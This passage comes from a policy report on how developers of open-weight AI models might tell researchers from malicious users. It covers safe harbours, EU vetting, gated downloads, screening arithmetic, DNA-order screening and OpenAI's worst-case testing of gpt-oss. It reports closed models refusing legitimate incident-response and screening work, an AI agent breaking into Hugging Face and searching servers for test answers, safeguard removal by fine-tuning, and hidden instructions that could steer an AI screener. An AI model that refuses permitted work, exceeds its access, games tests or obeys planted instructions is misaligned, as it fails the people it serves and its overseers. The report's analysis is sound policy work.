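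Under the proposal, protection depends on people's conduct rather than their identity, and the company would not be the only one to judge that conduct afterwards. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the final decision about who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not help malicious actors, since anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection and face the same penalties as before. They also point out that strict terms of service can discourage honest researchers from investigating the flaws that malicious actors exploit.

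Longpre and colleagues accept that the promise about accounts is harder to keep. A company that sees a stream of dangerous questions must decide whether to suspend the account before it knows what the person will do with the answers. They suggest that trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals after a suspension. Advance approval brings back some of the problems of affiliation, because a researcher must find an organisation willing to vouch for the work. Appeals avoid this but leave the researcher without access in the meantime.

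Companies have adopted the idea slowly. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which helps organisations receive reports of security flaws, announced a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for them to use. CyberScoop reports that the framework is meant to protect people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as those who look for conventional security flaws.

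The *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, is narrower. It defines good faith as complying with the policy, making a genuine effort to avoid harm, and giving the company a reasonable chance to fix a problem before publishing it. The definition excludes "efforts that knowingly accept risk of harm to people". The company promises not to take legal action against security researchers who meet these conditions, but the policy expressly does not cover model safety issues. Someone who finds that the company's model gives dangerous answers can report it to an email address, but without this protection.

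A test of conduct lets independent researchers and students qualify on the same terms as professors. The people it wrongly excludes are likely to be those who misjudge an unclear rule or cannot afford to defend themselves if a company disputes their conduct. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and refers both sides of a dispute to common practice in security research. AI testing has had less time to develop common practices. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that evaluators differed widely on whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to publish their methods at all.

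Malicious actors can pass a test of conduct by behaving well while they are being watched. The test also cannot be applied to people whose conduct no one can see.

### Official status

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators decide who counts as a "vetted researcher". Vetted researchers can get non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society in the EU, such as threats to elections. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A regulator in the country where the platform is established decides, normally within 80 working days.

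The scheme covers data, not model weights, so nobody needs this status to download a model. It now extends to an AI product because the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Official approval can exclude people who are plainly researchers, even though it sounds more reliable than a company's judgement. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on paid political content. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted the request, and they applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points. One was that they had not proved they were researchers. They worked full time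 at universities, but had submitted documents that were not in an official language of the authority making the decision.

The regulator may well have been right on other points. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that they had not justified the data they wanted or explained their security arrangements well enough. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and information security staff from the start. Unlike a large university, a small non-profit or an individual may not have such staff.

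The legal definition is also narrower than the everyday one. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that the EU's definition of a research organisation may exclude people whose employers also do other work, such as advocacy, which is common among those who study social impact. Article 40 does not require researchers to belong to a research organisation if they seek only data that is already public. In the *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, 82% of respondents came from universities or other academic institutions and 12% from non-governmental organisations. The remaining 6% were independent researchers, company staff and government employees. The survey does not show how many independent researchers would like access, since people who expected to be ineligible had little reason to respond.

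Location is a smaller obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who says the research organisation can be anywhere in the world if it is non-profit or reinvests its profits in research.

There is no comparable record yet of people who gained vetted status and then abused it. The checks on funding, data security and the project would stop some impostors who would pass a check of their email address alone. They would be less effective against a real scientist with a plausible project and a hidden second purpose.

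Such vetting also takes time. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the scheme opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Dunivin counted more than 32,000 papers that used open-weight models in the first half of 2026. One approval could support many papers, but the gap suggests that case-by-case review would be hard to extend to ordinary scientific use of open weights.

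### Military researchers and Llama

ChatBIT, the military tool that Chinese researchers built on Llama, is a hard case for all of these tests because the people who built it were real researchers. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the original Reuters story, describes a paper with six authors, including staff of China's Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, and academics from civilian institutions. The team fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for dialogue and question-answering on military subjects.

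ChatBIT may not have been very useful. Reuters could not confirm what it could do, and its developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. It used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. But how well the tool worked does not change the question of who counts as a researcher.

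All six authors qualify by affiliation. They worked at universities or state research institutes, and Meta's eligibility list for OPT-175B included people affiliated with government organisations. A non-commercial licence would not have stopped them either, because they were not selling anything.

They did break a more specific rule about purpose, Meta's ban on military uses, and the company told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised. This kind of clause covers the case that a research-only rule misses, but it can be too broad. Read literally, it might cover a civilian academic who tests how badly a model plans military operations in order to warn armies against relying on it.

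The team's conduct only partly fits that of external researchers. Its members published their work under their own names and described what they had done, as researchers normally do, but they had ignored the terms that came with the model. The American definition of good-faith security research does not help much, because it concerns people who look for flaws, and this team was building a tool.

Official status depends on which government grants it. Chinese authorities could vouch for researchers at their own military academy, but American authorities probably wouldn't. A European regulator applying Article 40 would reject the project because it did not concern risks in the EU, and would not need to decide whether the researchers were dangerous.

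The six authors were therefore external researchers in the ordinary sense, but also unauthorised users by Meta's definition. A policy that welcomes researchers and excludes malicious actors does not settle how to treat them, because the same people can fit both descriptions. Even with better identity checks, Meta would still have had to decide which armies, if any, it was willing to help.

### Removing safeguards to measure the danger

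In the second case, an evaluator and a malicious actor do the same thing for different reasons. Casper and colleagues argue that developers and evaluators need to test open-weight models under harmful modification. An evaluator therefore has reason to make or obtain a copy without safeguards, ask it dangerous questions and record how useful the answers are. A malicious actor might do the same and then use the answers.

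Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A person's employer is not enough to establish whether they count as an external researcher. An evaluator at a famous university might post the altered model online for others to use, while an independent evaluator might keep it on a secure machine and delete it after the test. A statement of purpose doesn't help either, since an attacker can also write "safety research". An authority could approve the project in advance, but someone who already has the weights can go ahead without asking.

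An evaluator and a malicious actor differ in their purpose and in how they handle the result, but others can see only the handling. An evaluator who follows the principles of good-faith research limits access to the altered copy, publishes measurements without the most dangerous answers, and tells the developer about serious findings. A malicious actor uses the answers or passes them on.

Some people fall between researchers and malicious actors, such as hobbyists who publish altered models because they dislike refusals. Under Thinking Machines' definition of good faith, knowingly accepting a risk of harm to people would be enough to disqualify them. This seems right if the aim is to reduce danger, but it means that someone can fail a test of conduct without being malicious.

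Careful handling can keep other researchers from fully checking a result, because they would need to examine the altered model that produced it. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe a similar conflict over sensitive platform data, which contracts may prevent researchers from sharing with reviewers. They suggest that such work may need new forms of peer review. Evaluators could share an altered model privately with a few reviewers, but they would again have to decide whom to trust.

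The disclosure rules from computer security also fit open-weight models imperfectly. A 90-day confidentiality period gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers hear about it, which makes sense for a hosted model. When people have already downloaded the model, the delay protects only those who later adopt the fix. An evaluator who finds a lasting weakness in a released model therefore has less guidance on when, or whether, to publish the details.

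### What is left after a non-gated download

A developer that offers a non-gated download receives no applications, so it can't check a downloader's employer or official status. It can still attach a licence that limits what the model may be used for, but people can download the model without stating a purpose. The developer learns that someone has ignored the limit only if that person's later behaviour comes to light.

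The remaining criterion is conduct, because a developer, a court or a site that hosts models can look at what a person did with the weights even if nobody questioned that person beforehand. But they can judge only what they can see, such as a paper, a published derivative or an attack. Meta and Reuters could identify the makers of ChatBIT because those researchers published their work. A group that adapted the same model in private would remain unknown, and so would a careful evaluator who tested an altered copy and then deleted it. Even when conduct comes to light, the person already has the weights, so the developer can use it to decide how to respond but not to decide who should receive the model.

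## Could a developer screen out malicious users before the download?

A gated download lets a developer review applicants before giving them the file. This can fail if the model leaks, as LLaMA did, or if the developer approves malicious users or rejects legitimate researchers.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Gated models*, Hugging Face's instructions for developers, anyone can download a model unless its developer turns on access requests. People who want the model must then log in to a Hugging Face account and agree to share their username and email address. The developer can also add its own questions. A sample form in the instructions asks for a company, a country and an intended use ("Research", "Education" or "Other"), and has a box to tick promising non-commercial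 use.

On Hugging Face, approval for gated models is automatic by default, so anyone who submits the form gets the files at once. With manual approval, applicants wait until someone accepts or rejects them. A developer can also run its own checks elsewhere and use a script to send the results to Hugging Face, as Meta did when it first released Llama 2. Approval applies only to individual accounts, not whole organisations. Gated datasets work the same way.

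The instructions don't mention Hugging Face checking an applicant's name, employer or purpose. With automatic approval, nobody has to read the answers before the download starts. With manual approval, the developer can investigate but may have only an email address and a few unverified answers to work from. The site does offer one automatic check, on location. A developer whose licence forbids distribution in the European Union can block users there, and Hugging Face identifies users' locations from their internet addresses.

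The developer can withdraw approval at any time. This stops further downloads from that account, but the person keeps any copy already made. A rejected user cannot apply for the model again from the same account, but the procedure does not tie accounts to verified identities.

Manual approval also takes time. Meta's *Hugging Face*, a help page for people who want Llama models, says a review can take up to a few days. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user waiting for access to several Llama models asked how to speed up approval. Someone replied that other people had uploaded copies of the same models without a gate. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a delay can send a legitimate user to a copy outside the developer's control. A malicious user could find the same copy.

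### Why intentions are hard to check

A form can record an applicant's employer but not their intentions, and a malicious applicant can select "Research" as easily as anyone else. Honest applicants often give no more detail than that. Companies that make DNA to order ask some customers to describe their intended use, because certain sequences could help someone build a pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reports that customers often write only "research purposes". Fuller answers can also be hard to judge. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering had to assess sequences from several unrelated organisms, and left with more sympathy for professional screeners. A reviewer of applications for a general-purpose AI model would have to assess a much wider range of projects.

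An honest answer can also become out of date. A student may apply for a model to finish a thesis, then become radicalised two years later and still have the file. A developer could review downloaders every year, as a bank can review its customers' accounts, but it could withhold only future versions.

Finally, the applicant may not be the only user. Carter and colleagues describe resellers who order DNA for customers whom the manufacturer never meets and sometimes does not know exist. Model weights are easier to pass on than DNA, because copying them is nearly free and the original owner keeps the file. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. Screening for malicious intent would not stop these users from publishing the weakened model.

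### The arithmetic of refusals

When very few applicants are malicious, even a fairly accurate check will refuse mostly legitimate users. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a model and 20 of them are malicious. A check that refuses 80% of the malicious applicants and 5% of everyone else would turn away 16 malicious applicants and 4,999 legitimate ones. About 1 refusal in 313 would be correct, and 4 malicious users would still get the model.

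In general, the share of refusals that are correct is

correct share = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the malicious share of applicants, r is the share of malicious applicants the check refuses, and f is the share of legitimate applicants it refuses. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Malicious refused | Legitimate refused | Correct refusals | Malicious admitted |
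|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4,999 | 1 in 313 | 4 |
| Check refuses 95% of malicious applicants | 19 | 4,999 | 1 in 264 | 1 |
| Check refuses 0.5% of legitimate applicants | 16 | 500 | 1 in 32 | 4 |
| 200 applicants are malicious | 160 | 4,990 | 1 in 32 | 40 |
| 2,000 applicants are malicious | 1,600 | 4,900 | 1 in 4 | 400 |

Catching more malicious applicants barely changes the share of refusals that are correct, because legitimate applicants far outnumber malicious ones. Reducing false refusals raises that share much more, but for even half of the refusals in the original example to be correct, the check could refuse only about one legitimate applicant in 6,250. The result is different if malicious applicants are common. Nobody knows how common they are, and the figure of 20 is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

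A check that wrongly refuses 312 people for each malicious one may still be worth having. If the harm grows with the number of malicious users, cutting that number from 20 to 4 prevents most of it. For a model that could help start a pandemic, many people would accept wrongly refusing 4,999 researchers. But a single malicious user may be enough to start one. If the check treats each applicant independently, the chance that it refuses all 20 malicious applicants is about 1%. It would have to refuse 99.5% of malicious applicants to have a 90% chance of stopping every one.

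Rejected applicants can also try again. If each of the 20 applied three times under different names, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, about 10 would get in. Stricter identity checks, which a law might one day require of hosting sites, would make repeat applications harder, but they would not catch a malicious user who applied under their real name.

A study of software shows how rare malicious cases can be. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 "skills", packages that people install to give AI coding agents new abilities, and confirmed that 157 of them (about 0.16%) were malicious. A scan for suspicious patterns in the files flagged 4,287 skills, of which only about 1 in 27 was a confirmed case. The researchers then ran the flagged skills in sealed test environments baited with fake passwords, and reviewed by hand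 those that behaved suspiciously. Of the skills that this second step labelled malicious, 99.6% really were. For the best method that relied on scanning alone, the figure was at most 1.1%.

The improvement came from watching what the files did. A developer cannot do the same with applicants, because they have not yet had the chance to misuse the model. Its information about them is more like the scan than the second step. Liu and colleagues also traced 54.1% of the malicious skills to one actor, and many suspicious applications could likewise come from a single person.

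### One leak is enough

In the example, the check admits 94,985 people, all of whom can copy the file. Suppose each of them independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, whether on purpose, through carelessness or because someone breaks into their computer. The developer should then expect about 9.5 leaks. If n users each have a leak probability of p, the chance of no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ, which here is less than 0.01%. With 200 vetted users and the same leak probability, the chance of no leak is about 98%.

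| People admitted | Chance that each one leaks the file | Expected leaks | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94,985 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | Below 0.01% |
| 94,985 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 94,985 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 13% |

The result for the large group depends heavily on p, the chance that any one user leaks the file, which nobody has measured. If p were only one in a million, even a very large group would probably not leak it. A developer that thinks 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are equally likely values of p should put the chance of no leak at about 45%, not near zero. Users also aren't independent, since hundreds of them might keep their copies on the same badly protected university server. In all these cases, adding users adds risk, and a small group is safe only if its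 members are reasonably careful.

A leak also lets the 16 malicious applicants whom the developer turned away download the model. Legitimate researchers may benefit less than attackers, because a university's lawyers might object to work on a leaked model.

Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to selected researchers and, as CyberScoop reported, promised to approve them case by case. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a link to the model on the forum 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single website can stop the sharing. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, this was a week after Meta began receiving requests. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page for the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

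Three months later, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask what had gone wrong. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, records their view that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". Better vetting might have helped, but whoever leaked the file may not have wanted to hurt anyone. The leaker could have been a real researcher who thought everybody should have the model, and a check for malicious intent would have given Meta no reason to refuse such a person.

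One leak is not enough to estimate p, which would also require knowing how many people Meta had admitted and how many other gated models never leaked. LLaMA was also unusually tempting in early 2023, when the public had few models like it. A gated model with abilities that no open model can match would probably attract the same interest today, and developers most want a gate to work for such models.

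### Customer screening at DNA companies

Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers for more than a decade. Typically, the company collects every customer's name, contact details and employer, and compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. If the order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, the company looks more closely at the customer and the intended use. Then it ships the order, refuses it or asks for more documents.

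Carter and colleagues compared four sets of guidance issued in 2024 and found that they agreed on this basic procedure but left companies to work out what counts as sufficient proof. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* similarly criticizes the lack of a clear definition of "legitimate". Companies must decide, for example, whether a scientist needs to have published on a pathogen before ordering part of it, or whether a company registration is enough for a new diagnostics business.

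Screening rules that sound sensible can exclude good laboratories. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit where Alexanian and co-author Boldrini work, writes screening forms for DNA companies. An early draft of one form asked established institutions for a biosafety officer's signature. After companies and scientists said that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, IBBIS allowed other kinds of evidence. Email addresses are also an unreliable check. DNA companies told IBBIS that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts even when they work at well-known universities.

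The best recent figures on accuracy and cost come from Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They paired each of 41 real researchers with an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. Human and AI screeners then checked where each person worked, whether the institution did life science, whether the email address belonged to it, and whether the person or institution was on a sanctions list. The screeners also looked for earlier work related to the order.

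The human screeners were correct on 89.0% of the first four checks, and the best AI system on 90.2%. With so few profiles, the study could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. The two human screeners were co-authors who knew the field but were not professional screeners, so professionals might do better. The AI models all date from before November 2025, so newer ones might also do better.

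The 90% accuracy applies to each check, not to each customer. If mistakes on the four checks were independent, about a third of customers would have at least one wrong result. Mistakes probably cluster among people who are hard to look up, so the share would be lower, but those people would bear more of the burden. Acelas and colleagues warn that researchers with little online presence, many of them in poorer countries, could face longer reviews. Their sample of 41 leaves out most such people because they found everyone in it through publications, patents or news stories.

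Cost is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Drawing on experience at the manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Diggans and Leproust (2019) wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that customer screening software still needed a lot of manual review because it flagged so many harmless people. Many respondents to a US government consultation said that reviewing false alarms was the greatest cost of screening, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. Acelas and colleagues put the cost of a fully manual check at $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 when an AI system gathered the information and a person made the decision.

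At those prices, checking all 100,000 applicants in the earlier example would cost about $1.4 million by hand or $118,000 with AI. Neither figure includes the cost of writing to applicants for more documents. Acelas and colleagues also cite a British estimate that checking an order with a worrying sequence costs £73. At that rate, giving every applicant the stricter check would cost about £7.3 million, which is a large sum for a university but a small one for a company that trains frontier models.

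The study gives some idea of how often honest applicants would run into trouble, but it doesn't show how many malicious applicants a check would catch. Its 41 profiles belonged to real scientists, some at sanctioned institutions, and none was an attacker with a cover story. The study therefore provides no figure to replace the 80% in the illustration.

Acelas and colleagues tested one invented customer who claimed to work for a company with almost the same name and web address as a real Belgian biotechnology firm. All ten AI set-ups noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted the false company, usually because they found accurate information about the real one and attributed it to the impostor. One case is too few to estimate how often such impostors would be accepted. Acelas and colleagues also warn that an applicant could hide instructions in a form or web page to steer an AI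 screener towards approval. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes a planned fuller test in which trial customers with different backgrounds would approach real companies in 2024 and 2025.

Acelas and colleagues suggest controlling access to AI models with biological abilities the way DNA companies screen their customers. This approach would not fit downloadable models perfectly. A DNA company can learn a lot from the order itself, and most customers never ask for anything worrying, so it can save close scrutiny for the few who do. People who apply for a model all request the same file, so their requests don't help the developer decide whom to scrutinize. A customer who wants more DNA must also pass another check, while a downloader has everything after one approval.

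Screening by DNA companies and AI developers shares a weakness, because an applicant refused by one supplier can go to another. Diggans and Leproust call this "venue shopping". Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, try to limit it by warning each other about orders that cause serious concern. But screening is still far from universal, and as of July 2026 no country explicitly required companies to screen their customers. For an AI model, the other supplier may be a rival developer with a similar ungated model, or a stranger with a copy of the gated one.

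### Defenders refused during a break-in

An incident at Hugging Face shows how a false refusal can hinder a legitimate user. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and spent a weekend moving between internal computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

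The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that they ran on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. Hugging Face did not name the closed models at first. The company later said they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

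OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks to measure what they could do, and the models searched the servers for the test's answers. No malicious person was involved, and OpenAI would have passed any reasonable identity check. Meanwhile, Hugging Face could not get help from the models it tried first.

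These refusals happened on hosted models, where the providers could read each request. They had more evidence than a download form supplies and still could not tell the two sides apart. But Hugging Face is a well-known company that any provider could have vetted in advance, and OpenAI added it to a programme for trusted cybersecurity users after the attack. The episode is therefore better evidence against judging people by the content of their requests than against checking who they are.

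It is also a single case, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has an interest in showing that they are useful. The company said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to choose in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. A gated download could work if approval came in time, but a defender who applied on the day of an attack might wait several days.

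Acelas and colleagues had the same problem in a study of DNA customer screening, which is meant to keep dangerous DNA away from attackers. They had to exclude several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these often refused to screen customers, citing biosecurity concerns.

### Where a gate helps

The strongest case for a gate is that it may deter casual misuse, even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. Someone who is curious or briefly angry may give up when a website asks for a name, an email address and agreement to terms. Signing up takes legitimate users little effort if approval is automatic. The deterrent disappears when a similar model is available without a form, so a gate matters most for a model whose abilities are new.

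Gating also gives the developer a record of applicants, which can be downloaded from Hugging Face and lists each person's username, full name on the site, email address, time of request and the decision on the request. If police later suspect someone of using the model in a crime, they can find out whether that person applied for it under a known name. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues for keeping records of DNA orders on similar grounds, and adds that people who know an order can be traced are less likely to misuse the DNA. The same effect seems plausible for models, although the letter provides no measurements of it.

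A record of who downloaded a model helps investigators less than a record of who bought DNA. An investigator can compare a pathogen with the sequences that companies have sold, but an attack planned with a model's help may carry no sign of which copy the attacker used. A developer can partly make up for this by putting a different identifier in each copy, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3, so that a leaked file can be traced to the person who received it. When the developer fixes a flaw, it can also use the record to notify everyone it gave the model to, which it cannot do after an anonymous release.

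Gates work best for small groups, because a developer with 200 applicants can phone each of them, ask for identity documents, speak to their employers and hear appeals from people it has refused. The manual check that Acelas and colleagues priced at $14.04 per person would cost less than $3,000 in total, so the developer could afford to spend ten or twenty times as long on each applicant. It can also ask how each group will protect the file, which may matter more than the group's motives. Hugging Face notes that developers often use gates to share early research models before a wider release. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai planned to share GLM-5.3 with selected launch partners first.

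Screening protects less as more users are approved. If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the file, a leak becomes as likely as not at about 6,900 users. Dunivin counted tens of thousands of papers that used open-weight models in half a year, so screening that allowed ordinary research would probably have to admit far more than 6,900 people.

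## How is release decided when users cannot be told apart?

A developer that wants tens of thousands of researchers to have its model cannot rely on screening users, so it has to base the release decision on the model itself. The usual method is to assume that a highly capable malicious actor will download the model, remove its safeguards and improve it, and then to ask whether release would still be acceptable. This requires no information about who downloads the model, but the developer does have to estimate what such an actor could achieve. The direct way to do that is for the developer to make the same kinds of changes before release.

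### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The first detailed public example came in August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Other developers had estimated the harm from open models by how often the models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates measure only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

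The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The team then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's best methods on the larger gpt-oss model. It made copies that almost never refused requests, and trained some of them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because it judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

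To find the marginal risk, the team compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it withholds a model until it has reduced the risk.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point higher on one test, lower on the others | Generally the highest, sometimes within the margin of error |
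| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Removing refusals greatly raised the score on one biology test, a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the altered copy scored above the estimated expert score of 20%. The altered copy still fell short of the expert benchmark of 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training aimed at that skill.

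Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. An attacker searching public code offline might accept that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available in downloadable models, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their findings contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

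The comparison has errors in both directions. The team did not give rival open models the same treatment, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the decision to release look more cautious. But the specialist training data was small and the software tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a low score is good evidence that a model lacks a necessary skill, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help someone complete an attack.

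METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine of them. One recommendation that METR considered urgent was to set clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

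OpenAI also did not assume the worst possible attacker, and METR notes that its review excluded actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and published the result for others to build on.

### Stronger open models since 2025

Downloadable models have clearly become better at cyberattacks since OpenAI tested gpt-oss, so those results are out of date. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. A little over a year earlier, the altered gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, though these were different tasks.

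Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a broad index of capability. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025. Some open models have therefore probably matched that system's general ability by now, but a general index does not show whether they match its knowledge of biology.

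OpenAI could point to two facts when it released gpt-oss: the altered model scored below a closed model that was itself below High, and comparable open models already existed. Developers of the strongest open models may now be able to point only to the second. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how Thinking Machines relied on it to release Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and tested copies trained to comply with harmful requests. Those copies gave no more help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models, so the company judged that release was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or their ease of use, might make existing dangers easier to exploit. It accepts that this reasoning will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

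### A lower danger threshold for open weights

After worst-case testing, a developer needs a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Tse and colleagues, in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, say that an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one, because a hosted model's monitoring and filters reduce some of the risk.

Suppose a company's hosted safeguards stop nine out of ten attacks that its model would otherwise help to succeed. A hosted model that raised an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points would then do about as much harm as an open-weight model that raised it by one. If the safeguards are weaker, the thresholds for the two kinds of model should be closer together.

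Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They ask developers to weigh four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced actor could make it do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. Better screening of DNA orders could therefore make it safe to release a model that was too dangerous a year earlier, and a new method of attack could make a previously safe model too dangerous. But none of the four has units, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

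The answer determines which of the framework's three zones the model falls in: green (full release), yellow (restricted or staged release) or red (suspension). If a model turns out to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public, others must respond by strengthening their defences.

Open weights cause the most trouble in the yellow zone. A company that hosts a model can handle a yellow rating with identity checks and filters for as long as the model is available. A developer that publishes the weights gives up those safeguards, so it needs a reason to think the model has become green.

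The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. Models that exceed them get the most intensive testing and an independent audit, while models well below them get lighter checks. This saves small developers a lot of work, but if closed models become very dangerous, an open model could be well below them and still be capable of serious harm.

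Few developers seem to do this kind of testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. Some developers may have run unpublished tests, but for most of these releases the public has little reason to believe that anyone examined the worst case.

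### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test can try to make the worst case less bad by filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Training the model to refuse does not improve the worst case, because people can undo that training.

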